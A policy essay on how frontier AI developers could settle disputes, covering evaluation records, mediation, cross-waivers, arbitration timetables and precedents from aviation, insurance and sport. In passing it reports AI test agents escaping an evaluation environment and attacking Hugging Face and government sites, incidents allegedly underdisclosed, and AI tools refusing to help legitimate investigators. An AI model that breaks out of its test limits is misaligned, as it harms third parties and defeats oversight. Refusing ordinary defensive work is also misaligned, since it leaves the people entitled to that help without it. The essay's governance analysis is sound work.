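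Such a dispute would depend heavily on the evaluator's records. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that contracts cover one engagement and neglect the infrastructure it runs on. If an evaluator discovers a fault months later, the client may have no right to know whether its tests were affected. The article recommends borrowing a practice from software maintenance, where companies record which version ran, how it was configured, who approved it and what changed. With that record, an expert could probably decide in days who had left the connection open.

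Victims also need to be told about a breach, because they may not notice it themselves. Two of the organisations that Anthropic managed to reach after its review had noticed nothing until it told them. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular informed all four developers of the problem in late July, but they disclosed it separately over about seven weeks. A testing contract could require whichever company discovers a breach to notify the owner of the affected system within, say, 72 hours.

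### The case for mediation

JAMS, which sells mediation, proposes that companies hold joint technical sessions before years of litigation harden both sides' positions. Neither company would have to publish proprietary details.

Hugging Face had recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions from its systems, and OpenAI had the models' messages and reasoning. At sessions in July, a neutral engineer could have merged the two into one timeline and marked each entry as agreed, disputed or unknown. The engineer could also have read confidential material that neither company would show the other.

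Negotiations after the sessions could also have covered problems that money would not fix. For five days Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, so a commitment to staff an emergency contact line would have been useful. When it tried to analyse the attack, commercial AI tools refused to process the code because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to use GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. JAMS suggests that companies give legitimate defenders authenticated access to capable tools during an incident, and OpenAI could have promised to do this.

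However, Delangue's demands show how little a victim can get by negotiating with a company that does not need its consent. OpenAI had no contract with Hugging Face to lose. If Hugging Face had been willing to sue, mediation would have offered it more.

California law generally keeps anything people say or write for a mediation out of later civil cases. This makes it safer for engineers to be frank, but it might make a joint timeline prepared for a mediation useless to other victims of the same agents. JAMS itself accepts that mediation cannot supply an authoritative public finding. Companies could partly address this by commissioning the timeline separately, under a contract that requires them to publish it, and keeping only the negotiations private.

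### Agreeing in advance not to claim

Companies can avoid arguments about fault by agreeing in advance that each will bear its own losses. The states that built the International Space Station did this in Article 16 of their 1998 agreement. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and the European partners each waive claims against the others for damage arising from station activities, even if negligence caused it. If a Russian cargo craft struck a Japanese laboratory, Japan would pay for the repairs.

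This is called a *cross-waiver*. Each state must also make its contractors and users accept it, since a Japanese contractor could otherwise sue the Russians over the same collision. The waiver does not cover wilful misconduct, intellectual property claims, or claims by injured people and their families. Outsiders, such as a farmer whose barn was hit by debris, can also still seek compensation.

If consultations fail, the partners may choose mediation or arbitration, but the agreement does not require either. They can manage without a compulsory tribunal partly because the waiver prevents many of the most expensive disputes. The waiver also requires little court enforcement, because whoever suffers a loss bears it. If a partner or contractor sued despite the waiver, the court where it filed could dismiss the claim.

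Offshore oil companies use a similar arrangement, known as *knock-for-knock*. Each company on a platform pays for injuries to its own employees and damage to its own equipment, whoever caused them. An injured worker has not signed these contracts and can sue any of the companies, so each company also gives the others an *indemnity*, a promise to reimburse them if its own employees sue.

These clauses can themselves lead to long disputes. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, the operator compensated victims and families, then claimed the money back from the contractors that employed the workers. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the operator's claims in 2002, even though the operator was partly to blame.

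The clauses also have limits. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, an American judge held that BP had to cover certain compensation claims against Transocean, the rig's owner, but not punitive damages or civil penalties. Similarly, a waiver between OpenAI and Hugging Face would not have stopped California from seeking penalties.

The main objection to waivers is that they make carelessness cheaper. Suppose developer A tests dangerous agents, and developer B runs a platform that those agents might attack. Each year, there is a 10 per cent chance that A's agents escape and do $100 million of damage to B. A can reduce the chance to 4 per cent by spending $2 million a year on isolation. B can halve the damage by spending $1 million a year on its own security.

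| Who takes precautions | Annual spending | Expected annual damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Only A | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Only B | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| Both | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |

The two companies' combined cost is lowest if both take precautions. Under a waiver, A pays for none of B's damage, so it has no financial reason to spend the $2 million. B still spends its $1 million because this saves it $5 million, and the combined cost is $6 million. If A must pay for all damage, A takes precautions but B has no financial reason to.

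If A has to pay only when it has been careless, both companies take precautions. A spends $2 million to avoid an expected bill of at least $5 million. B then bears the damage from any escapes despite A's care, so it spends $1 million to cut that expected loss from $4 million to $2 million. The total cost of precautions and expected damage falls to $5 million.

But this rule requires someone to decide after each escape whether A was careless. The rule saves $1 million a year compared with the waiver, and when both companies take precautions, an escape happens once every 25 years on average, so the waiver would be cheaper only if each dispute cost more than $25 million. A lawsuit between large developers could cost that much, but a decision by a standing expert probably would not.

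The example leaves out what an escape costs A itself. Even with a waiver, A would pay for isolation if each escape cost it more than about $33 million, because a six-percentage-point drop in the chance of an escape would then save it more than the $2 million that isolation costs. OpenAI now faces two lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack, and it paused training of its latest models after cases involving American government websites became public. No waiver would have removed those large costs. The space station partners have an even better reason to be careful, since their astronauts live in the same structure.

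Developers that share a data centre or a test site are in a somewhat similar position, so a waiver might suit them. It would suit Hugging Face much less, because a platform that others may attack gains little from their promise not to sue it for attacking them.

Developers could also make the waiver conditional. A would be protected only if an outside inspector had approved its isolation within the past year and A had not changed it since. In the example, A would spend the $2 million to keep its protection, and B would still secure its own systems. An adjudicator would usually have to check only a certificate and a configuration log. Insurers could cover the remaining losses, and they sometimes arbitrate such claims among themselves.

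### Why air accident investigators don't assign blame

When an aircraft crashes, one body investigates the cause and others decide who should pay or face punishment. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and can issue subpoenas. It lets the airline and the manufacturers take part, because their engineers know the aircraft best, but excludes their lawyers and insurers. Under federal law, people suing for damages cannot use the board's report as evidence, but they can use the factual records its investigators compile.

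Separating the investigation from any lawsuit encourages people to tell the truth. A mechanic who expects an investigator's notes to appear in court has a reason to stay silent about a missed check. The separation also changes what investigators look for. A court can stop once it has found enough fault to decide the case, but an investigator looks for every cause that someone could remove, including a badly placed switch that nobody is legally to blame for.

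AI developers have no such protection. LASST's complaint quotes OpenAI's account of the test (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026), and California's complaint relies partly on the number of incidents OpenAI acknowledged to investigators. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that their companies should write less down. Preserving evidence now has legal consequences too. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all material related to the attack (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026).

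However, the alleged gap between 80 incidents and 27 disclosures is a good reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure. In aviation, operators must report accidents, and regulators and courts can still act against a careless airline using evidence they gather themselves.

Developers could copy part of this with a contract to fund a permanent investigation team, give it their logs, and not use its conclusions against one another in arbitration. But the contract would not bind LASST or California, which could still ask a court for the team's findings. Only legislation could reliably keep those findings out of outsiders' lawsuits or compel a company that had not signed to hand over its logs.

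### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Some developers have already agreed to share information about dangers. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all of its member companies had signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers three subjects:

- vulnerabilities, such as flaws that could let someone bypass a model's safeguards
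- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon

The Forum's public description of its agreement on sharing warnings does not mention a mediator, an arbitrator or compensation for a member harmed by another member's model. The full text does not appear to be public, so it could contain a dispute clause, but such an agreement would not obviously need one.

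Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belonged to the Forum when Irregular told them about its faulty test environment. It is not publicly known whether they used the agreement to share what they knew with each other. As the Forum has described it, the agreement covers what members tell each other, so the companies' separate announcements would not have breached it. Hugging Face was not a member when the companies signed, so the agreement gave it no right to OpenAI's traces.

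## Can adjudicators be neutral, fast and trusted with secrets?

A standing expert or panel could settle many disputes between frontier developers, such as whether a model crossed an agreed threshold. The developers would have to find adjudicators who understand frontier models but are independent of both sides. The adjudicators would have to decide before a newer model made the question pointless, and they would need to see material that neither company would show a rival.

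### Finding people without ties to a developer

JAMS (2024) has published arbitration rules specifically for AI disputes, and its appointment method is typical. If the parties can't agree on a sole arbitrator, JAMS sends them at least five names. Each side may strike two and ranks the rest, and the candidate with the best combined ranking is appointed. For a panel of three, JAMS sends at least ten names and each side may strike three. The parties and the arbitrator must disclose anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about the arbitrator's impartiality. A party can later challenge the arbitrator only with information it did not have at the time of selection, and JAMS decides the challenge itself.

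Neutral adjudicators may be hard to find because few people can judge whether testers tried hard enough to get a model's best performance. Many of those who can learned the skill at a developer, or at an evaluator that relies on developers for access and contracts. Former employees of a developer may still hold shares in it.

Suppose 200 people are qualified to adjudicate, and each frontier developer has a disqualifying tie to a quarter of them. If the ties are independent, about 112 people could hear a dispute between two developers (200 × 0.75²). In a pact among six developers, where every ruling affects all of them, only about 36 could serve (200 × 0.75⁶). The true number would probably be higher, because the same people tend to have ties to several developers. But some of those people would be busy, and others would hope to work for a developer, a conflict that disclosure forms don't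 cover.

Someone with ties to one party can sometimes still serve as an arbitrator if those ties are disclosed. In *Commonwealth Coatings v. Continental Casualty* (1968), a subcontractor lost an arbitration and then learned that the supposedly neutral arbitrator, an engineering consultant, had earned about $12,000 from the other side over several years. The US Supreme Court set the award aside because nobody had told the subcontractor. Justice White added that a business relationship need not disqualify an arbitrator if both parties know about it, since arbitrators are often useful because they know the market. The International Bar Association's guidelines take a similar approach to recent professional work for a party, but they rule out anyone with a significant financial interest in a party. An engineer who tested developer A's models two years ago might therefore serve if developer B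 agreed, but an engineer with a large holding of A's shares could not.

Developers could let each side appoint an adjudicator. Each side could then make sure that somebody on the panel understands its technology, but it would also look for somebody sympathetic. Albert Jan van den Berg, himself an arbitrator, reported in 2010 that in a sample of investment cases, nearly all of the 34 dissenting opinions favoured the party that had appointed the dissenter. The parties could have produced this pattern by choosing arbitrators who already shared their views, even if the arbitrators felt no loyalty to them. However, when Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev gave arbitration professionals a hypothetical case and randomly assigned which side had appointed them, the professionals tended to favour that side.

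An institution such as JAMS can appoint the whole panel, which removes any pull on arbitrators to favor the developer that appointed them. The developers then depend on the institution's list of arbitrators, and lawyers on that list who know technology in general may know little about AI evaluations.

If developers agree on a roster in advance, they can check its members for conflicts before anyone knows which disputes will arise, then draw a panel by lot when one does. Twelve members on annual retainers of $150,000 would cost six developers $300,000 each per year. In return, the members would give up consulting for any developer and sell their shares in developers. A member who wants reappointment has a reason to please the developers who pay the retainers, so single terms of perhaps four years would be safer, though they would use up a small pool of candidates faster.

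The shortage of conflict-free specialists matters less if a retired judge, who probably has no history with any developer, chairs the panel. Engineers could then advise the chair in writing, and both sides could contest their advice. An engineer's disclosed tie to a developer would do less harm than if the engineer had a vote. The panel would need conflict-free specialists only where it must rely on their word alone.

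### Deciding before the next model arrives

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and, according to Reuters, Opus 5.5 in September, with versions 4.7, 4.8 and 5 in between. A new version came out roughly every two months, and commercial arbitration takes much longer than that.

| Procedure | Time to a decision | What the loser must do |
|---|---|---|
| ICC arbitration | 26 months on average, for cases that ended in 2020 | Comply with the final award |
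| Arbitration under the JAMS AI rules | About 165 days from the first procedural conference, plus the hearing itself | Comply with the final award |
| Dispute board under the FIDIC contracts | 84 days from referral | Comply at once, and object within 28 days to keep the right to arbitrate |
| UK statutory adjudication | 28 days from referral, or 42 if the claimant agrees | Comply at once, and contest the decision later |

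The JAMS figure includes up to 75 days for exchanging evidence, 60 more until the hearing starts and 30 for the award after the hearing closes. Arbitrators can extend these periods for good cause. Goodwin's *The Case for Keeping AI Disputes Out of Court* (2026), published by a law firm that advises AI companies, notes that the average federal civil case takes nearly three years.

FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, publishes standard contracts for large construction projects. Under the 2017 edition of these contracts, the parties appoint a board of one or three people at the start, and the board visits the site every 70 to 140 days. When the board decides a dispute, the parties must comply promptly. If neither party objects within 28 days, the decision becomes final. If either objects, the parties have 28 more days to negotiate before either can begin arbitration.

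The Dispute Resolution Board Foundation has reported that about 98 per cent of disputes referred to boards end without arbitration or a lawsuit. The Foundation exists to promote boards, and many of its members earn fees by sitting on them. Even if the figure is right, it does not show that the boards decided correctly, because a loser may accept a bad decision if overturning it would cost more than complying.

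A board's decision also binds the parties only by contract. In 2008, a board ordered the Indonesian gas company PGN to pay a contractor about $17.3 million. PGN refused, and the contractor needed two arbitrations and a 2015 ruling by Singapore's Court of Appeal to establish that PGN had to pay while the underlying dispute continued.

British law avoids this delay for construction contracts. Under a 1996 statute, either party can start an adjudication at any time. The adjudicator should receive the case within seven days of the notice and must decide it within the next 28 days. Courts then enforce the decision quickly, even when it is wrong. In *Bouygues v Dahl-Jensen* (2000), an adjudicator's arithmetic error meant that the main contractor had to pay the subcontractor when it should have received money. The Court of Appeal held that the decision was still binding because the adjudicator had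 answered the right question, even though his answer was wrong. The court delayed payment only because the subcontractor was insolvent and might never have repaid the money.

No such statute covers compute leases or evaluation agreements. Developers could copy the deadlines into a contract, but their position would be closer to that of the contractor in Singapore than to that of a British builder.

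"Obey now, contest later" also works best for disputes over money, because a tribunal can later order the winner to repay it with interest. If an adjudicator wrongly makes A hold back a model for two months, no later ruling can restore the sales A loses to rivals. A wrong decision in A's favour is no easier to reverse, since A cannot recall a model once customers have copied its weights, or undo harm the model has helped someone do. A quick ruling on a release should therefore expire soon, perhaps after 30 days, unless a fuller hearing extends it.

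Slower arbitration is still useful because a ruling on what "cheating" means in a shared test protocol would apply to every later model version, even if the case took 26 months and outlasted about 13 versions.

### Inspecting a secret model

JAMS wrote its AI rules partly to protect secrets. A default protective order applies unless the parties agree on another. According to JD Supra's *JAMS unveils new arbitration rules for artificial intelligence disputes*, the order lets a party require that only the other side's lawyers see sensitive material. A party shows its models, training data, hardware and software only to experts, in a secure environment that it sets up, and the experts may not remove anything.

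If both parties ask, the arbitrator appoints the experts, looking first at a list that JAMS maintains. Abbott and Garrie, the two lawyers who created the rules, argue in *How Building Dispute Resolution into AI Agreements Will Help* (2024) that this avoids a battle between rival experts. But both parties must ask, so a developer that expects to do better with its own expert can decline.

The owner's control of the environment is a bigger weakness in a dispute over an evaluation. An expert who wants to rerun a test needs the right model, enough chips and the agreed software. The owner could provide a weaker version of the model, or watch the expert's queries and work out what the rival suspects. Developers could guard against substitution by recording a cryptographic hash of each model when its training ends. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing the file almost certainly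 changes the string. The expert would recalculate the hash in the secure room and compare it with the recorded one. The contract should also specify what the expert may take out of the room, because the JAMS ban, read strictly, could cover even handwritten notes.

Some facts may be too sensitive to show even the tribunal. The arbitration rules of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, allow a *confidentiality advisor* to study secret information and answer the tribunal's questions about it without showing it to the tribunal or the other party. Developers could similarly have cleared reviewers read every transcript of a test and report, for instance, that the model completed 57 of 100 tasks honestly.

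### What can the loser challenge?

Suppose B says that A's model crossed the threshold, and the reviewers find that it did not. B loses without having seen a transcript. It can still argue that a reviewer had a conflict of interest, that the test used the wrong version or too few attempts, or that the tribunal misapplied the scoring rule to the reported totals, but it cannot argue that the reviewers misjudged a particular run. A owns the transcripts, so if it loses, it can search them for such mistakes.

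B might go to court, and its chances would depend on the seat of the arbitration. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes an English case, *P v D* (2019), in which the High Court set aside an award because it rested on a finding that nobody had put to the relevant witness. In England, the losing party must also show substantial injustice, meaning that the tribunal might well have decided differently. Showing this is hard for a company that doesn't know what the evidence was. French courts can annul an award that depends on evidence the parties never had a chance to debate, so secret review looks riskier with a French seat.

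B's position improves if it agrees to the procedure in detail beforehand and gets something in return:

- B can submit test tasks under seal, and the reviewers must run them.
- B can nominate a cleared expert who sees everything but may tell B only whether the reviewers followed the protocol.
- A second reviewer scores a random sample of transcripts without knowing the original scores. If the original reviewers misjudged 10 per cent of the runs, a sample of 30 would include at least one of the errors about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰).

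The reviewers should report totals and reasons, and leave the tribunal to apply the contract. If they reported only that the model passed, B could say that the arbitrators had let someone else decide the case.

### AI systems as adjudicators

An AI system could read thousands of transcripts overnight. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) launched a tool called the AI Arbitrator. Its developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). It originally handled only two-party, documents-only construction disputes. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* now also lists commercial cases. Both parties must opt in.

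The parties file their arguments and evidence, then correct the system's summaries of them. The system analyses the issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing. The parties never see the analysis or the draft. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* puts the filing fee at $2,500 and says the association had not published firm guidance on how closely the human must review the submissions. An arbitrator who signs a fluent draft after an hour's reading has left much of the decision to the system.

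The association projects that a case will take 30 to 45 days, compared with 60 to 75 for an ordinary documents-only case, according to Akin Gump. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not produced its first award as of March 2026, so any savings claimed by then came from trials. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026) forecast that similar tools would provide "rough, interim justice" on routine construction claims below an agreed value, much as dispute boards do. Such tools might also suit claims between AI developers for fee reductions after short outages.

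*Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration* (Broyde and Mei, 2024) argues that the Federal Arbitration Act allows two developers to have an AI system decide their dispute without a human arbitrator. It reasons that the Act enforces the procedure the parties choose, so it doesn't matter whether an AI system counts as a person, and that outsiders have no good reason to forbid a choice made by informed adults. The argument is strongest for two large companies with their own lawyers, but it comes from a law journal, not a court, and covers only American law. In France, only a natural person can serve as an arbitrator. Akin Gump warns that a court abroad might refuse to enforce an AI system's award under the New York Convention because it was not "made by arbitrators", and sees some risk even if a human signs the award.

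A court can annul an award if the arbitrator uses AI carelessly. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in a dispute over C$1,225,000 because every legal authority in it was fictitious. Mayer Brown calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The arbitrator said he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. The court found that he had improperly delegated his decision, though it accepted that arbitrators may use AI for assistance.

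Another problem is that one of the developers in a dispute may have built the adjudicator. The AI Arbitrator runs on OpenAI's models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, an extract from The Verge's 2026 article of the same name. If OpenAI were a party, it could try thousands of versions of its argument on the same model and file the one that won most often. It would also control updates to the model. Switching to Claude or Gemini would not help if Anthropic or Google belonged to the same pact.

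The choice of model can matter even when neither party built it. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, three members of Kleros, a company that resolves disputes with crowdsourced jurors, describe giving AI models 99 customer complaints against a cryptocurrency exchange. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, closer to the human jurors' results. Opus 4.8 disagreed with Opus 4.7 in 11 cases and favoured the exchange in ten of them.

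The experiment did not test whether a model favours its maker, and nobody knows the right answers to the 99 complaints. Kleros also sells an alternative. But the experiment shows that updating a model can change who wins, so a contract would have to specify the exact version. The Kleros members suggest approved lists of models, a right to challenge them, and panels of several models. A panel would average out differences between models but not a bias they all share.

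For now, developers would do better to use AI to sort evidence. A model from outside the pact could flag the runs that look like cheating for people to read first. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained* advises arbitrators to disclose outside AI tools that materially affect their reasoning, and a developers' contract could require this disclosure.

### A 30-day timetable

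Suppose A and B have agreed that neither will release a model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours until extra safeguards are in place. A announces a new model and says its horizon is 30 hours. B has seen results that suggest 60 hours. Their contract provides a roster and a frozen test protocol, and it requires the model to be held back while a dispute is pending. Day 0 is a Monday.

| Day | Step |
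|---|---|
| 0 | B sends notice with one question: is the horizon above 40 hours? A deposits the model's hash and its existing test records with a neutral custodian |
| 2 | An institution draws a retired judge and two engineers from the roster, and they disclose any ties |
| 3–4 | Either side can challenge a member within 24 hours, and the institution decides by the end of the next day |
| 7 | A opens the secure room. Reviewers check the hash, and B hands over its sealed tasks |
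| 8–12 | The reviewers carry out 100 runs on tasks that take a skilled person about 40 hours |
| 10–18 | They score the runs as these finish, and a second reviewer rescores 30 |
| 21 | The panel and both parties receive the totals and reasons, without the transcripts |
| 23 | Each side files up to ten pages of comments |
| 25 | The panel holds a half-day hearing by video |
| 30 | The panel issues a short reasoned decision, which takes effect at once |

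The testing fits in the time available if each run takes no more than a day and A supplies enough chips for 25 runs at a time, because the 100 runs then take at most four days. If each transcript takes two hours to score, the 130 scorings take 260 hours, or about five and a half working days for six people.

Meeting the deadline makes the estimate less accurate. Suppose the model succeeds in 50 of the 100 runs, so that the best estimate of its horizon is 40 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is about 40 to 60 per cent, which corresponds to a horizon of about 23 to 70 hours on the curve from the earlier scoring example. Halving the interval for the success rate would take 400 runs, with four times as many chips and more than 800 hours of scoring. A's claim of 30 hours and B's suspicion of 60 are both consistent with the shorter test's result, so the panel could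 decide only by following whatever rule the contract sets for uncertain results.

A could also gain by stalling if the duty to hold back the model ended automatically on day 30. The contract should extend that duty by a day for every day that A is late in opening the room or supplying chips, but not for delays caused by B. After the panel decides, either side could take the decision to full arbitration within 28 days. A would have to hold back the model in the meantime only if the panel had found it above the threshold.

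## When have rival companies agreed in advance to arbitrate?

Clothing brands, insurers and stockbrokers have agreed, often with direct competitors, to arbitrate future disputes. Sports federations and athletes have done the same. Their reasons for accepting arbitration were very different, and a member that ignores a ruling risks much more in some of these schemes than in others.

### Clothing brands and factory safety

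On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories in Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. The following month, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. According to *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020), more than 200 companies from over 20 countries joined it.

Independent engineers inspected the factories. Each brand had to make its suppliers fix the hazards by fixed deadlines and offer them commercial terms that let them afford the repairs. A brand that pays more for shirts from a safe factory can lose business to a rival that doesn't, and the Accord reduced this disadvantage by imposing the same duties on many competitors at once. A safety pact between AI developers would face a similar problem.

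Public anger after the collapse also pushed brands to join, but Walmart and Gap stayed out and helped set up a separate scheme with weaker legal obligations. Gap had said it would sign if the Accord changed how courts would become involved in disputes.

A complaint under the Accord went first to a steering committee of three brand members, three union members and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote, and either side could then appeal to arbitration.

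Two union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, complained that two brands had let suppliers miss their deadlines and had not made the repairs affordable. The committee's three brand members rejected one of the complaints and its three union members supported it, according to *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017) of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague. The committee reported that it could not decide either complaint. The unions began arbitrations in July and October 2016, and the Court administered both.

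The brands argued that the tribunal could not hear the claims, because the Accord allowed an appeal only against a decision and a deadlocked committee had not made one. In September 2017 the tribunal rejected this argument. The Accord did not specify what form a decision had to take, and a 21-day deadline left little time for a long written judgment. The committee had investigated both complaints and told the parties in writing how the process had ended. If the brands had won this point, three brand members voting together could have blocked any claim against a brand. Developers that set up a first-stage panel should decide in advance what happens if it is tied.

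The arbitration clause had other gaps. It named no seat, no governing law and nobody to appoint an arbitrator if the parties disagreed. For procedure, it referred to a model statute that the United Nations had written for legislatures, not to a working set of arbitration rules. Both brands said these defects might make the clause unworkable, but they agreed to arbitrate the two disputes anyway. Less willing opponents could have spent months contesting the clause. Even with both sides willing, almost seven months passed between the first notice and the appointment of a presiding arbitrator.

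The two sides also disagreed about secrecy. The unions wanted to publish nearly everything, while the brands wanted to conceal even the existence of the cases. The tribunal let basic information about the proceedings become public but kept the brands' names secret, partly because the Accord protected information linking a brand to particular factories.

Both cases settled before the tribunal made an award. On 22 November 2017 the tribunal issued another order about which documents the parties had to hand over. The next day the first brand and the unions told the tribunal that they had agreed to suspend their case, and they had settled by 15 December, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018). The second brand settled in January 2018, eight days after the unions filed their reply, as the unions' lawyers at Covington (2018) noted. The timing suggests that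 the prospect of having to produce evidence encouraged both settlements, but the brands may have had other reasons.

The first settlement's amount is unpublished. The second was for $2.3 million: $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 for a union support fund, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). The repair money averages at most about $13,000 per factory. IndustriALL also credits the arbitration with speeding up repairs. One supplier had finished roughly half of its repairs in October 2016 and more than 90 per cent a year later, though many other suppliers were still near 50 per cent. Both brands later met all the terms of their settlements, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018).

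The unions had to pay an initial deposit of €150,000 towards the tribunal's costs, and Covington represented them for free. A claimant without free lawyers might not have brought the cases. *Model Arbitration Clauses for Disputes Arising Under Enforceable Brand Agreements*, from the workers' rights group Global Labor Justice, credits the Accord with historic progress on safety but criticises its dispute procedure as too expensive, slow and opaque.

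Later versions of the agreement changed the procedure:

- The 2018 version named The Hague as the seat, Dutch law as the governing law and the Permanent Court of Arbitration as administrator. It also adopted a proper set of arbitration rules.
- In 2021 the signatories added an optional streamlined arbitration, according to The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord*. Pogust Goodhead (2021), a law firm, describes a revised process in which the Accord's staff first investigate the complaint and the parties can try mediation.
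- The current agreement, the International Accord (2023), provides for a single arbitrator, whom the parties choose jointly, and uses rules written for labour disputes. If the parties can't settle, the steering committee must issue a decision on the merits. The agreement does not explain how an evenly divided committee would do this.

The 2023 agreement expires on 31 December 2026 but renews automatically for three years unless someone gives notice at least 90 days earlier. A brand can also decline to renew its part in a national programme, as Hugo Boss did in Pakistan in January 2026. It decided to return after months of criticism from unions and campaigners, according to TexTalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026). The International Accord nevertheless reported in 2026 that a record 300 brands had signed.

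Unions brought both arbitrations, and no brand is known to have brought one against another. A brand that accused a competitor would invite questions about its own suppliers. The unions owned no factories, and their members' lives depended on the repairs. A pact that only developers could join would have no party like the unions, and its members might quietly tolerate each other's breaches. They could avoid this by giving an outside body, such as an evaluator, the right to bring claims and by funding its legal costs in advance.

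### Insurers and small claims

American insurers arbitrate against each other far more often. When two cars collide, a driver's own insurer often pays for the repairs first. If the other driver was at fault, the insurer that paid then claims the money back from that driver's insurer, a process called *subrogation*. The two insurers may disagree about who caused the crash or how much the repairs should have cost.

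Many insurers send these disputes to Arbitration Forums, a non-profit organisation that began this work in the 1940s. It now has more than 5,100 members and processes over 1.1 million cases a year. According to Arbitration Forums' *How to Join*, a company joins by signing an agreement for each type of claim it wants to include, and each agreement binds the company from the date it signs.

Members must then arbitrate eligible claims against each other up to a limit, which is $100,000 for property claims. They should try to settle first. According to Arbitration Forums' *Frequently Asked Questions about Property Arbitration*, a member with a larger claim can reduce it to $100,000, or arbitrate the full amount if the other company agrees.

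The arbitrators are experienced claims staff from member companies, who may not hear cases involving their own employers. Their awards are final and generally have no effect on other claims from the same accident. An insurer can therefore lose a $5,000 arbitration over a damaged car without weakening its defence against an injured passenger who sues for $2 million. Arbitration Forums can expel a company that breaks the rules.

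Insurers join mainly because arbitration is cheaper than going to court. In 2008 Arbitration Forums resolved nearly 500,000 disputes worth more than $2.4 billion and claimed to have saved insurers over $700 million in litigation costs, according to Claims Journal (2009). That is about $1,400 per dispute, where the average dispute was worth $4,800. Arbitration Forums has a reason to overstate the savings, but even a third of that amount would be attractive on claims this small.

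Insurers can also tolerate mistakes because they have so many cases. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 disputes a year, each worth $4,800. The awards are right on average, but the errors in individual awards have a standard deviation of $2,400. If the errors are independent, their total has a standard deviation of $240,000 (2,400 × √10,000), or 0.5 per cent of the $48 million in dispute. For an AI developer with only four disputes a year of equal size, and the same proportional error in each, the standard deviation would be 25 per cent of the total in dispute. That developer would have good reason to pay for more careful decisions.

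### Stockbrokers and compulsory membership

American stockbrokers have less choice about arbitration than insurers do. The New York Stock Exchange provided for arbitration between its members as early as 1817. FINRA, which now runs the industry's main scheme, requires its more than 3,000 member firms to arbitrate most business disputes with each other. Firms don't need an arbitration clause in their contracts with each other, because each accepted FINRA's rules when it joined.

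A common dispute begins when brokers leave one firm for another and try to take their clients with them. The first firm can ask a court for a temporary order to stop this. If the court grants one, FINRA's hearing on a permanent order must begin within 15 days. Three arbitrators with industry experience decide larger cases between firms. Most of the thousands of arbitration cases FINRA receives each year involve customers or employees rather than two rival firms.

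The losing firm has 30 days to pay unless it asks a court to set the award aside. If it doesn't pay, FINRA can suspend it on 21 days' notice. Suspension is a serious threat because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA. Without that law, a suspended firm could keep trading as a non-member.

The Securities and Exchange Commission also has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and it can review FINRA's disciplinary decisions. This gives a small firm some protection if its larger competitors try to use the rules against it. But some customers still never collect their awards, partly because a firm that has gone bankrupt or left the industry has little reason to fear suspension.

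Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to model the Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA. They could copy FINRA's arbitration rules, but if the authority remained a private organisation, it could not stop an expelled developer from training and selling models unless a law required developers to be members.

### Athletes and urgent technical rulings

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne often has to decide technical questions quickly. The International Olympic Committee set it up in 1984. Olympic athletes and the international federations that run Olympic sports must accept its jurisdiction. CAS receives hundreds of cases a year about doping, eligibility, football transfers and other matters. Federations control who can enter their competitions, so they can exclude an athlete who defies a ruling.

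During the Olympics, a temporary division of CAS aims to decide each case within 24 hours, although it can extend the deadline. At the 2024 Games in Paris, it had to decide whether the coach of the American gymnast Jordan Chiles had challenged her score within the one-minute limit. The arbitrators found that the coach was four seconds late, and Chiles lost her bronze medal. The American gymnastics federation then produced a video that it said showed a challenge after 47 seconds. CAS replied that its rules did not allow it to reopen the case. In January 2026, Switzerland's highest court sent the case back so that the arbitrators could consider the video.

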